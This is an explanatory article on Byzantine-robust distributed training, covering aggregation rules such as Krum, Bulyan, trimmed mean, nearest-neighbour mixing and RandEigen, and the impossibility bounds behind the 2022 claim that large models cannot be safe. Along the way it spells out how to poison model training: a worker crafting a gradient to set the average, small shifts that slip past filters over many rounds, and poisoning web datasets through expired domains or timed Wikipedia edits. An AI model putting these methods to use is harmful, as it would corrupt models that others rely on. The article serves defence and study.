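# Can large machine-learning models be made provably safe? Impossibility results from distributed learning

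## What a provable guarantee means when many parties train one model

Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a machine-learning model when some of the machines or people contributing to it may be faulty or hostile. It takes its name and much of its method from distributed computing, which studies systems of many communicating machines. Most of its results are theorems proving either that a training method keeps the harm below a stated bound or that no method can. In 2022 El Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-authors argued that the impossibility proofs rule out large models that are both accurate and secure.

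The theorems and the proposed ways around them all address how much damage bad contributors can do to the model the others wanted, when at most f of the n contributors are bad and nobody knows which. The answer can change if the assumptions change, so it means little unless they are listed with it.

### Distributed gradient descent

A machine-learning model is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a large language model, d is in the billions. To train the model, developers measure its error on examples (the loss) and adjust the parameters to reduce it. One machine is far too slow for this, so they split the work across many. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used 16,384 processors to train Llama 3 405B. The paper's own 8.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards on home and office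 internet connections, which joined and left over 40 days.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which a server coordinates n workers. A worker is any machine or user that computes updates to the shared model from its own data. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current parameters, written θ, to every worker.
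2. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data: a list of d numbers, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose.
3. The workers send their gradients g₁, …, gₙ back.
4. The server averages them and moves a small step the other way: new θ = θ − η × (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where η is the step size.

Data centres often train without the server. The processors exchange gradients among themselves and each applies the same update, which is the same computation. When connections are slow, workers may take many steps alone and send only the accumulated change. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, with 30 local steps per round and a plain average at the end of each round.

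If the workers' gradients are averaged, a single worker can control the update. Suppose a model has one parameter with the value 5.0, a step size of 0.1, and four workers, three of which return 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fourth returns 1.0, the average is 1.0 and the parameter moves to 4.9, as it should. If the fourth returns −7.0 instead, the average is −1.0 and the parameter moves to 5.1, so the loss goes up. A worker that knows the other three values sum to 3 can make the average equal any target T by sending 4T − 3. For an average of 1,000, it sends 3,997. It can do this in all d coordinates at once.

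Lidin and colleagues rescale each participant's update relative to the median size, so that no participant dominates by sending an enormous one. A bad participant can still send an update of ordinary size that points the wrong way. The aggregation rule is the function that combines the participants' gradients into a single update, and it need not be an average.

### Byzantine workers and poisoned data

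The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, who "may do anything they wish".

With three generals, one traitor is enough to defeat every scheme for reaching agreement. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. One of the two is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which from the messages. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell the other lieutenant to retreat, that lieutenant has to obey for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to show that, with ordinary messages, any number of generals can reach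 agreement only if more than two-thirds are loyal.

In machine learning, a Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The letter f stands for the number of such workers, or for an assumed upper limit on it. A trusted server makes the problem easier than the one the Byzantine generals faced, because every worker reports to one place and cannot send conflicting messages to the others. Without a server, the generals' threshold applies again, and Liu and colleagues extend their server-based results to a peer-to-peer network only when f is below n/3.

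Faulty hardware is the best-documented source of Byzantine behaviour. Crashes are disruptive but visible. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and operators handle these by restarting from a saved copy. Silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error, is harder to deal with. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that ageing parts and manufacturing defects can cause it, and that error-correcting codes can miss it.

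In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took fifteen machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service for this defect and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine in parallel. On twelve of the fifteen, the error in the gradient never exceeded 2 per cent of the gradient's true size; on the worst machine it reached about 5 per cent. But over many steps the parameters drifted away from the correct ones, and in some fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) the loss spiked and the model was ruined. The size of the initial error is a poor guide to the outcome. In the fault-injection experiments of *TrainSDC* (2026), some large deviations faded as training went on, while other faults biased later updates and left lasting damage. These faults do not resemble a worker that can set the average to any value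 it chooses, and theorems about Byzantine workers cover them only because the theorems allow a faulty worker to send anything.

The assumption that some participants are malicious fits better when anyone may join. Lidin and colleagues did not require participants to be on an approved list, and at least 70 took part. Each round, they filtered out submissions that looked low in quality or made in bad faith, such as suspected copies of someone else's work.

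Many attackers, though, corrupt only the training data, while the training procedure itself is followed correctly. This is called data poisoning. Scraped web text is an obvious target. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two methods: an attacker can take over expired web domains that a published dataset still lists, or edit crowd-sourced pages such as Wikipedia's just before someone takes a snapshot of them. Attackers can also use fake accounts. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi imagined a video platform that updates its recommendations from users' behaviour, where a few hyperactive accounts pull the average towards a conspiracy theory. He offered this as an illustration, without measurements.

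*Robust Distributed Learning*, a set of lecture slides by El Mhamdi, counts anything that gives rise to gradients as a worker, including a social media account. This is mathematically convenient, but it overstates the power of the account's owner, who supplies only the clicks while the platform computes the gradient. A defence proved against Byzantine workers also holds against data poisoners, because Byzantine workers can do everything poisoners can. An impossibility proof, however, may not apply to poisoners, because it may rely on an attack that no choice of data could produce.

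Every result needs a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, change and control. El Mhamdi's slides describe the usual one as "omniscient ≠ omnipotent". The attacker may know the honest gradients and the server's aggregation rule, and may coordinate all f bad workers, but cannot alter the server or anyone else's messages.

### What resilience promises

Suppose each worker i has a loss Lᵢ(θ), the average error of the model θ on that worker's data. If every worker is honest, the natural goal is to minimise the average of all n losses. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call that goal "vacuous" once some workers are Byzantine. For example, suppose three honest workers have the losses (θ − 9)², (θ − 10)² and (θ − 11)², so the best compromise among them is θ = 10. If a Byzantine fourth worker claims the loss (θ − 1000)², the average of all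 four is minimised at θ = 257.5. Even a server that solved this problem perfectly would produce a model that is useless to the honest workers and is what the attacker wanted.

The target is therefore the loss over honest workers only. Write H for the set of n − f honest workers and L_H(θ) for the average of their losses. Allouah and colleagues call a method (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine workers, it outputs parameters θ̂ with

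L_H(θ̂) − min L_H ≤ ε,

where min L_H is the lowest honest loss that any parameters achieve. In the example min L_H is 2/3, because no single value suits all three workers. An output of 10.5 exceeds that by 0.25, and an output of 257.5 exceeds it by about 61,000. Resilience with ε = 0.25 would permit the former and exclude the latter.

The server cannot compute L_H because it does not know who belongs to H. Analysts use the definition to judge a method, which must satisfy it for every possible choice of H.

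The guarantee is also narrower than "safe" suggests. It applies to an average, so a resilient model may still fail badly on a few inputs or for a few users. It is weaker still for neural networks, whose loss surfaces have many valleys, because finding the lowest one is generally infeasible. For these models, Allouah and colleagues guarantee only an approximate stationary point, meaning parameters at which the honest gradient is close to zero, and the resulting model can be good or mediocre. Papers also define ε differently, so their values can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues measure it as the distance between the output and the best parameters, because multiplying every loss by ten changes the loss gap but not the best parameters.

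### Why no guarantee survives when half the workers are bad

Suppose two workers train a model and only one is honest. Worker A's data give θ = 0 as the best value, and worker B's give θ = 10. The right answer is 0 if A is honest and 10 if B is honest. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a method without randomness has to give the same output in both. Choosing the midpoint, 5, leaves an error of 5 whichever worker is honest. The dishonest worker also controls how far apart the two values are. If B is dishonest and reports 10,000, the midpoint is off by 5,000, so no fixed bound on the error can hold.

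This is essentially the proof Liu and colleagues give. For any promised accuracy ε, they place the two best values slightly more than 2ε apart, so that no output lies within ε of both. The same argument applies to more workers when they split into two camps of equal size. The messages don't show which camp is honest, so only a majority could break the tie.

The proof covers only deterministic methods, but randomizing the method would not help the server. An output cannot be close to both values, so in at least one of the two cases the chance of a good output is at most one half. The breakdown point is the fraction of Byzantine workers at or above which no method can guarantee a bounded error. By this argument, it is never above one half, and it can be lower, depending on how much the honest workers' data differ.

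The argument also assumes that the workers' messages are the server's only evidence. A server with trustworthy data of its own could try both answers and see which works better. The validator in the run by Lidin and colleagues does something similar when it applies a participant's update to the model and checks whether the loss falls on small batches of data. This check takes the system outside the conditions of the proof, but it has no proven guarantee of its own, and the validator scores only some participants each round.

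### How to read an impossibility theorem

A lower bound is a proof that every method in a stated class has at least a given error on some input. That input may differ from method to method, and it may never occur in practice. A lower bound therefore does not imply that every method fails on every dataset, or that a particular company's next training run will go wrong.

Allouah and colleagues prove their lower bound with a typical construction. They assume smooth, bowl-shaped losses and a cap on how far the honest gradients may differ. They then use simple quadratic functions to build two scenarios that differ only in which workers are honest, so that any output does badly in at least one of them. The bound still applies to some extent to neural networks, whose losses are not quadratic bowls, because a method guaranteed to work on a broad class of problems that includes these quadratics cannot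 beat the bound on them. Theory of this kind cannot settle whether a given network, on the data people actually have, comes close to the hard case. Experiments can settle this only in part because, as El Mhamdi points out in slides, a successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a defence that survives the attacks someone happened to try may still fail against others.

The assumptions behind a bound matter as much as the bound itself. The two-thirds requirement for the generals assumes unsigned messages. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can be solved for any number of traitors if the generals sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them. El Mhamdi reports a similar reversal for training in which the server does not wait for slow workers. No method tolerates even one Byzantine worker if delays are unlimited and a worker may contribute any number of times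 in a row. A guarantee becomes possible again if consecutive contributions are limited.

Lamport and colleagues wrote that they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to error than this one, and that they had seen plausible informal "proofs" of false results. Their warning also applies to the plain-language arguments above.

### Three things a proof can be about

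Resilience is a property of a training method. An analyst proves it before training begins, and it holds for every run that satisfies the assumptions, including that no more than f workers are bad. Where one person can open a thousand accounts, that assumption may well be the one most likely to fail.

Another kind of proof uses the record of a training run as evidence that someone carried out the computation they claim on the data they claim. Such a proof could expose a trainer who secretly ran another program, which no theorem about the advertised method could do. It would not expose poisoned data, because a record of training on a doctored web page can still be accurate.

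The last thing a guarantee can cover is the finished model, treated as a fixed function regardless of how it was trained. The usual aim is a certificate, which is a proof that a given output cannot change under any attack within a stated limit, such as altering a few words of the input. Relying on a certificate doesn't require trusting the people who trained the model, but the certificate covers only the specified outputs and attacks.

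## Krum and later rules for combining updates

A server that averages gradients lets a single worker set the update, and giving the workers unequal weights does not prevent this. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every linear combination λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with non-zero weights. A Byzantine worker that wants the result to be U subtracts the others' weighted gradients from U, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. If its weight is smaller, it sends a larger vector. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server does not know which worker is Byzantine.

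A workable rule therefore has to depend on how the gradients compare with one another. One obvious rule picks the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest. Blanchard and colleagues show that this tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two who cooperate. Suppose three honest workers send 0, 1 and 2, one Byzantine worker sends 97, and its partner sends 25, the average of all five numbers. The squared distances from 25 to the rest sum to 6,914, while those from 2, the best honest value, sum to 9,559, so the server picks 25.

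### Krum

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, avoids this problem by leaving distant vectors out of the sum. The server needs to know n and f. In each round, it does the following.

1. For each gradient, it computes the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The total is that gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update and discards the rest.

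In an example with six workers and f = 1, each score is the sum of three distances. Workers A to E are honest and Z is Byzantine.

| Worker | Gradient | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 5 | 8 |
| B | (2, 2) | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| C | (2, 3) | 1, 2, 4 | 7 |
| D | (3, 1) | 2, 5, 5 | 12 |
| E | (4, 3) | 4, 5, 5 | 14 |
| Z | (−12, 5) | 178, 200, 205 | 583 |

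Krum returns B's gradient, (2, 2), which is about 0.45 away from the average of the honest gradients, (2.4, 2.2). A plain average of all six gradients would give (0, 2.67).

Krum does not identify the Byzantine worker, though. If Z sends (1.5, 2) instead, its score is 1.75, lower than B's 2.25, so Krum selects it. The error roughly doubles, to 0.92. The proof permits this kind of harm. Krum selects a Byzantine gradient only if its score is no higher than any honest gradient's. When n > 2f + 2, at least one of the neighbours counted in that score must be honest, so the selected gradient cannot be much farther from the honest gradients than they are from one another.

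The guarantee holds only under a demanding condition. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients are independent noisy estimates of one true gradient, and they require the true gradient to be longer than a typical worker's error multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For 20 workers and f = 4, this factor is about 9.5. Larger batches help because averaging over 100 times as many examples cuts the error tenfold. But the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and more noise makes that region larger.

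Krum takes time proportional to n²(d + log n), mostly spent comparing every pair of gradients. Its running time grows only linearly with d, an advance over methods from distributed computing whose running time grew like nᵈ.

### Why closeness means little in high dimensions

A vector close to the honest ones is a reasonable update in two dimensions, but it may not be when the model has a million parameters. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) point out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that two vectors can be close overall but far apart in one coordinate, by a margin that grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

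This is because squared distance sums the differences over all d coordinates. Suppose honest gradients vary independently around the true gradient, with a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate. The expected squared distance between two of them is 2dσ², while a vector at the true gradient has an expected squared distance of only dσ² from each. An attacker can therefore start at the true gradient and shift a single coordinate by σ√d, and the vector will still be no farther from the honest gradients, on average, than they are from each other. With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.01, that is a shift of 10 in a coordinate where honest workers differ by about 0.01.

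As El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault put it, "convergence is not enough". A large change to a few parameters, perhaps even one, can steer a neural network to a poor local minimum, where the gradient is small and the convergence theorem therefore holds.

In their remedy, Bulyan, the server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the gradient selected each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f values nearest the median of the n − 2f values. With 11 workers and f = 2, it keeps seven gradients and averages three values per coordinate. If the seven values are 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.04, 1.05 and 11.0, the median is 1.01 and the result is 1.00. The value 11.0 has no influence, even if the rest of that gradient was ordinary. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault prove that an attacker can then shift a coordinate by only order 1/√d, rather than order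 √d.

Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers, so that each run of Krum has enough honest gradients and honest values remain a majority in the second stage. With 100 workers, its theorem allows 24 to be Byzantine, compared with 48 for Krum's. The computation still grows as n²d. The experiments used models with about 80,000 and about one million parameters.

### Attacks spread over many rounds

Bulyan limits how far an attacker can shift a value, but a small shift may be enough. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) measures attacks in standard deviations of the honest workers' values and finds that shifts within the ordinary variation of those values get past both Krum and trimming. Because Bulyan combines the two, these shifts get past it too.

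Small shifts do serious damage by accumulating. Krum and Bulyan use only the current round's gradients, so an attacker can shift the aggregate in the same direction every round without standing out in any of them. Honest noise largely cancels over many rounds because its direction is random. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker shifts the aggregate by 0.5 each round, then after 100 rounds the noise has added up to about 10 and the shifts to 50.

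Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), proved that attackers can coordinate across rounds in this way until training diverges, even against a rule that limits the harm in every single round. They proposed that each worker send its momentum, a running average of its own gradients:

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient.

Averaging over time removes much of the noise in honest workers' updates before the server compares them. The noise's standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its original value at β = 0.9 and to 7 per cent at β = 0.99. Honest updates then cluster more tightly, so a Byzantine worker has more difficulty passing off a harmful update as ordinary variation.

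The drawback of momentum is that old gradients describe the loss at parameters the model has since left, so a larger β makes the average more out of date. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, balance this staleness against the reduction in noise and obtain, for bowl-shaped losses, a final error that does not depend on the noise in the workers' gradients. Momentum cannot remove lasting differences between honest workers. If one hospital's patients are older than another's, the two hospitals' gradients will still differ after any amount of averaging over time.

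### Measuring how well a rule works

Krum's original guarantee assumes that all honest workers draw on similar data. To compare rules without that assumption, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that treats the inputs simply as n vectors, wherever they came from. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every choice of vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S containing n − f of them,

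‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²),

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared error if S happens to be the honest group. The average on the right is that group's total variance, which measures how much its members disagree. A smaller κ is better. In the six-worker example the honest total variance is 1.6 and Krum's squared error is 0.2, a ratio of 0.125. But κ has to cover the worst ratio over all inputs and all possible honest groups, so one good result shows little.

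The definition is useful because κ appears directly in a bound on the trained model's error. Let G², a measure of heterogeneity, be an upper bound on the total variance of the honest gradients throughout training. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule finds parameters where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. If the data are identical, G is zero and the bound shrinks to zero for any finite κ, but otherwise an error bound proportional to κ remains however long training continues. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is one form of a lower bound that limits all these methods.

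Krum does poorly on this measure when few workers are Byzantine. If one worker in 1,000 is Byzantine, the lower limit on κ is about 0.001. But Krum returns a single worker's gradient, which is typically about one standard deviation from the average, so Krum's κ stays near 1 or above however small f is. The same holds for the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each coordinate.

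A coordinate-wise trimmed mean does better in the worst case because it keeps most of the data. For each coordinate, the server sorts the n values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) is the usual reference for this family of rules. In the six-worker example, the first coordinates are −12, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and dropping −12 and 4 leaves an average of 2. The second coordinates give 2.5. The result, (2, 2.5), is slightly worse than Krum's on these numbers. In the worst case, however, trimming has a κ proportional to f/(n − 2f) as long as f is not close to half of n, so its error falls as the share of bad workers falls.

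### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* also shows how to repair rules such as Krum. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself. In the example, each of A to E has the other four as its nearest neighbours, so all five become the honest average, (2.4, 2.2). Z becomes (−0.8, 2.6), the average of itself with A, B, C and D. Given these six vectors, Krum returns exactly the honest average.

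A subtler attacker would get its vectors included in some of the honest workers' averages, which would introduce an error. Allouah and colleagues prove that this error is limited. Mixing reduces the variance of the honest vectors to a fraction of order f/n and moves their average only a little, so a rule with a constant κ has a κ of order f/n after mixing. No rule can improve on this order by more than a constant factor, and the result holds for any f below n/2.

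An earlier method, called bucketing, also averages before aggregating, but it groups the workers at random. This reduces the variance on average, but an unlucky draw can give much weaker protection. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives the same guarantee every time, but like Krum, it requires computing the distance between every pair of vectors.

Allouah and colleagues report that mixing combined with momentum significantly outperformed earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. Their most exact theorem covers a version in which every worker computes the gradient on all of its data in every round, which usually takes too much computation. For the practical version, which uses random batches and momentum, the guarantee holds on average over the batches.

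### MultiKrum

Krum also wastes work, since it discards the gradients of all workers but one. MultiKrum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 5 in the six-worker example, it drops Z and returns the exact honest average. But averaging more gradients does not always help. With m = 3, MultiKrum averages A, B and C to get (1.67, 2.33), which is farther from the honest average than B alone.

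Practitioners nevertheless seem to prefer MultiKrum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which MultiKrum was more robust than Krum and trained faster, including some in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper. The theory lagged behind these experiments. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version that runs Krum m times, but left open the version that computes the scores once.

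Bareilles and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on that version's κ. They define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule is robust, so each rule has exactly one κ*. The following figures use their formulas with 100 workers and f = 10.

| Rule | κ* is at most | κ* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, earlier bounds | 6.75 | 0.125 |
| Krum, 2026 bounds | 6.56 | 1.20 |
| MultiKrum with m = 90, 2026 bounds | 2.62 | 0.50 |

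MultiKrum's upper bound is much lower than Krum's. Its lower bound comes from an example in which the rule discards honest workers' gradients. With ten workers and f = 2, suppose two send −1, six send 0 and two send a value just under 1. Based on its scores, MultiKrum keeps eight gradients and drops the two at −1, so it returns about 0.25. But the workers at −1 may be honest and those near 1 Byzantine. The honest average is then −0.25, the squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, which gives a ratio of 4/3.

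The upper bound is not tight. If f = 0 and m = n, MultiKrum is a plain average of honest gradients and has no error, yet the bound is still 1. So the theorem does not show that MultiKrum's error vanishes as bad workers become rarer, a guarantee that the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing have. When bad workers are few, the upper bound also stays constant as m grows, until m exceeds about 17 per cent of n.

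Bareilles and colleagues (2026) describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee, under a different measure, for a slightly modified MultiKrum whose scores count one more neighbour. The numerical part of the 2026 paper plots the bounds without training any models.

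### Error that does not grow with dimension

A constant κ can still permit a large error, because total variance adds up the variance of all d coordinates. The *Trilemma* paper by Allouah and colleagues therefore uses a stricter version of the definition. It keeps the left side and replaces total variance with the largest eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance matrix, also called the matrix's spectral norm. This number is the variance along the single direction in which the honest vectors disagree most:

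‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (largest variance of the vectors in S along any one direction).

In the six-worker example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.07, not far below the total variance of 1.6. If honest vectors scatter equally in a million directions, with variance 1 in each, the total variance is a million but the largest eigenvalue is 1.

This difference explains why two papers appear to disagree about the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the rule a κ that does not contain d, while *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) lists its error as growing with √d. Both are right, because the first measures the error against total variance and the second against the largest variance in any single direction.

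In their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), Diakonikolas and Kane explain how a method can meet the stricter standard. A small group of bad vectors can move the average far only if they lie far out in some direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Suppose 10 per cent of the vectors are bad and their average is a distance b from the honest average. They move the overall average by 0.1b and add at least 0.1 × 0.9 × b² to the variance in that direction. If b is 100, the average moves by 10 and the variance rises by at least 900. Conversely, if the variance of all the vectors is at most 1 in every direction, b cannot exceed 3.33 and the average cannot move by more than 0.33. This calculation does not depend on d.

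A server can apply the argument by searching for a group of n − f vectors that do not differ much in any direction. Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging (SMEA), the rule in the *Trilemma* paper, picks the group whose covariance matrix has the smallest maximum eigenvalue and returns the group's average. It achieves a κ of order f/n under the stricter definition, without assuming anything about how the honest vectors are distributed. But with 100 workers and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups, too many for a server to try even once.

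Iterative filtering is much faster. The server finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, removes the vectors farthest out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has suspiciously high variance. According to Lee and colleagues, this still has two practical drawbacks. The server needs a threshold for suspicious variance, which depends on clean gradients it may not have. The running time also grows at least as fast as nd², and d² is 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters.

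Lee and colleagues address both problems with an algorithm called RandEigen. It uses a fast randomized procedure to approximate the direction of greatest variance, and it replaces the threshold with a check on whether the filtering has converged. Its running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors, and its error bound does not grow with d. The proof requires fewer than one-twelfth of the vectors (about 8 per cent) to be bad, though the algorithm was effective in experiments with 20 per cent. The proof also assumes that the clean vectors are stable, which roughly means that leaving out a small share of them barely changes their average.

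In tests mainly on image classifiers, with some on language models, Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen neutralized ten poisoning attacks, including one designed to defeat filters of this kind. When there was no attack, it reduced accuracy by no more than 2 per cent. It ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. They acknowledge that an attack could still succeed through shifts too small to count as outliers in any one step.

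A bound that is "independent of d" is also weaker than it seems when there are few workers. The covariance matrix of 90 honest vectors has at most 89 directions with any variance, whatever d is, so its largest eigenvalue is at least 1/89 of the total variance. If each of a billion coordinates has independent noise of variance 1, the total is about a billion and the largest eigenvalue is at least 11 million, so even a rule with an ideal dimension-free bound may err by thousands. The bound still depends on the dimension indirectly, through the disagreement among honest workers. That disagreement would be small only with many more vectors, or with gradients that really vary in few directions. By the same arithmetic, the trimmed mean's disadvantage in this setting is a factor of at most √89, or about 9, whereas √d would suggest more than 30,000.

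### Running these rules on large models

None of the experiments described so far shows that a rule with a proven bound can protect a model with billions of parameters. The larger Bulyan model had about a million parameters, nearest-neighbour mixing was tested on small images, and RandEigen's reported speed comparisons start at vectors of 1,000 entries. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model with untrusted participants, but they screened and rescaled the updates and then took a plain average, a method for which nobody has proved a comparable guarantee.

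Memory is also an obstacle at that size. A server can compute an average by adding each gradient to a running total as it arrives, so it needs memory for only one vector. Krum, trimming and filtering all need the separate gradients. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model of Avraham and colleagues, at four bytes per number, one gradient takes up about 34 gigabytes and 100 take up 3.4 terabytes. Several machines could share that load, since squared distances and trimmed means can both be computed on separate blocks of coordinates. But data centres that sum gradients in transit never collect the individual vectors, so they would have to change how their machines communicate to use any of these rules.

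## The 2022 argument that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

Krum, trimming and the other replacements for the plain average all leave an error that grows with the disagreement among honest workers. A cleverer rule might do better, unless there is a limit that no rule can beat. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised 2023), El Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-authors argue that there is such a limit, and that it leaves little room for guarantees about very large models. Most of the paper surveys existing theorems. What it adds is a chain of reasoning from those theorems to commercial language models and recommendation systems:

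1. Developers train large models on data from enormous numbers of people whom nobody has vetted, including the operators of fake accounts.
2. High accuracy requires a model with very many parameters that memorises much of this data.
3. The people differ greatly from one another, and so do their gradients.
4. Training securely on such data is at least as hard as estimating the average of the honest people's vectors when some of the vectors are malicious.
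5. No method can estimate that average accurately when the vectors are long.

"Secure" here includes privacy, and a separate theorem in the paper limits how accurate an average can be if it hides each person's contribution. The paper's conclusion is that "large AI models are bound to be dangerous."

### Why the argument turns on averages

The paper treats each user as a worker, so n is the number of users and f is the number of bad ones. Gradient descent averages the users' gradients in every round. A server that could always recover the average of the honest users' gradients could train as if the bad users were absent, so a good average is enough for secure training. The fourth step also requires the converse, that secure training is impossible without a good average.

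The converse comes from a very simple learning problem. Give each honest user i a vector xᵢ and the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², the squared distance between the model's parameters and that vector. The average honest loss is then

L_H(θ) = ‖θ − x̄_H‖² + V,

where x̄_H is the average of the honest vectors and V is their variance. Since V does not depend on θ, the best parameters are exactly x̄_H, and any other choice costs its squared distance from x̄_H. A training method that worked for every learning problem would work for this one, and it would therefore estimate averages securely. If nobody can do that, nobody can have the training method either.

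El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, proved a version of this equivalence for networks with no trusted server. They related learning to a task called averaging agreement, in which each machine starts with a vector and the honest machines must approximately agree on one vector near the average of theirs. Any solution to this task yields a learning method, and vice versa, so limits on one also apply to the other. The proof that a learning method yields a solution to averaging agreement uses only squared-distance losses like the one above. For machines that work in synchronised rounds, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* also gives a lower bound that grows with the ratio of bad machines to honest ones.

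### Theorem 2 and its proof

The fifth step of the chain is the paper's Theorem 2. Let Δ be the greatest length a user's vector can have. The theorem states that no method can guarantee an estimate x̂ with

‖x̂ − x̄_H‖² ≤ f²Δ² / (2(n − f)²)

for every list of n vectors and every group H of n − f users who might be the honest ones.

The proof needs only one list of vectors. Let u be any vector of length 1, and suppose n − f users send −Δu and the remaining f send +Δu. Two scenarios are consistent with what the server receives.

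- The f users who sent +Δu are bad. Every honest user sent −Δu, so the honest average is a = −Δu.
- The f users who sent +Δu are honest, and f of those who sent −Δu are bad. The honest group then has n − 2f vectors at −Δu and f at +Δu, so its average is b = −Δu + (2f/(n − f))Δu.

The distance between a and b is 2fΔ/(n − f). The server returns the same x̂ in both stories, because it receives the same list in both. A detour through x̂ cannot be shorter than the straight line from a to b, so

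‖x̂ − a‖ + ‖x̂ − b‖ ≥ 2fΔ/(n − f).

At least one of the two distances on the left is therefore fΔ/(n − f) or more. Its square is at least f²Δ²/(n − f)², which is twice the bound in the theorem, and this completes the proof. According to a footnote in the paper, the same argument works with any constant below 1 in place of the 1/2. The result also holds if the server makes random choices, because the inequality holds for the average distances over those choices.

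Suppose ten users each send a number between −4 and 4, and two of the users are bad. The server receives eight −4s and two +4s. If the bad users sent the +4s, the honest average is −4. If they sent two of the −4s, the honest average is −2. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its best choice is −3, which is off by 1 either way. The formula gives the same error, 2 × 4/8 = 1.

El-Mhamdi and co-authors then apply the bound to a model with d = 10¹² parameters and one bad user in a thousand. This makes f/(n − f) equal to 1/999, and its square is about one millionth. If each entry of a user's vector has a size of about 1, the vector's length is about √d, so Δ² is about 10¹². The squared error therefore cannot be pushed below about 10⁶. (The theorem as printed gives half of that, and the sharper constant in the footnote gives the full figure.) They call one bad user in a thousand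 extremely optimistic, given how many fake accounts platforms report. Their references include a 2019 CNN Business story about Facebook removing 5.4 billion fake accounts that year.

### What a squared error of a million amounts to

The figure of a million depends on the units of the loss. If a developer multiplies the loss by ten and divides the step size by ten, training proceeds exactly as before, but the squared error is a hundred times larger. The error therefore has to be measured against another quantity, and the natural choice is Δ, the length of the longest vector a user can send. The paper does not make this comparison. A squared error of 10⁶ corresponds to an error of length 1,000, and Δ is 1,000,000, so the error is 0.1 per cent of Δ. Spread evenly over the parameters, it is 0.001 in entries whose typical size is 1.

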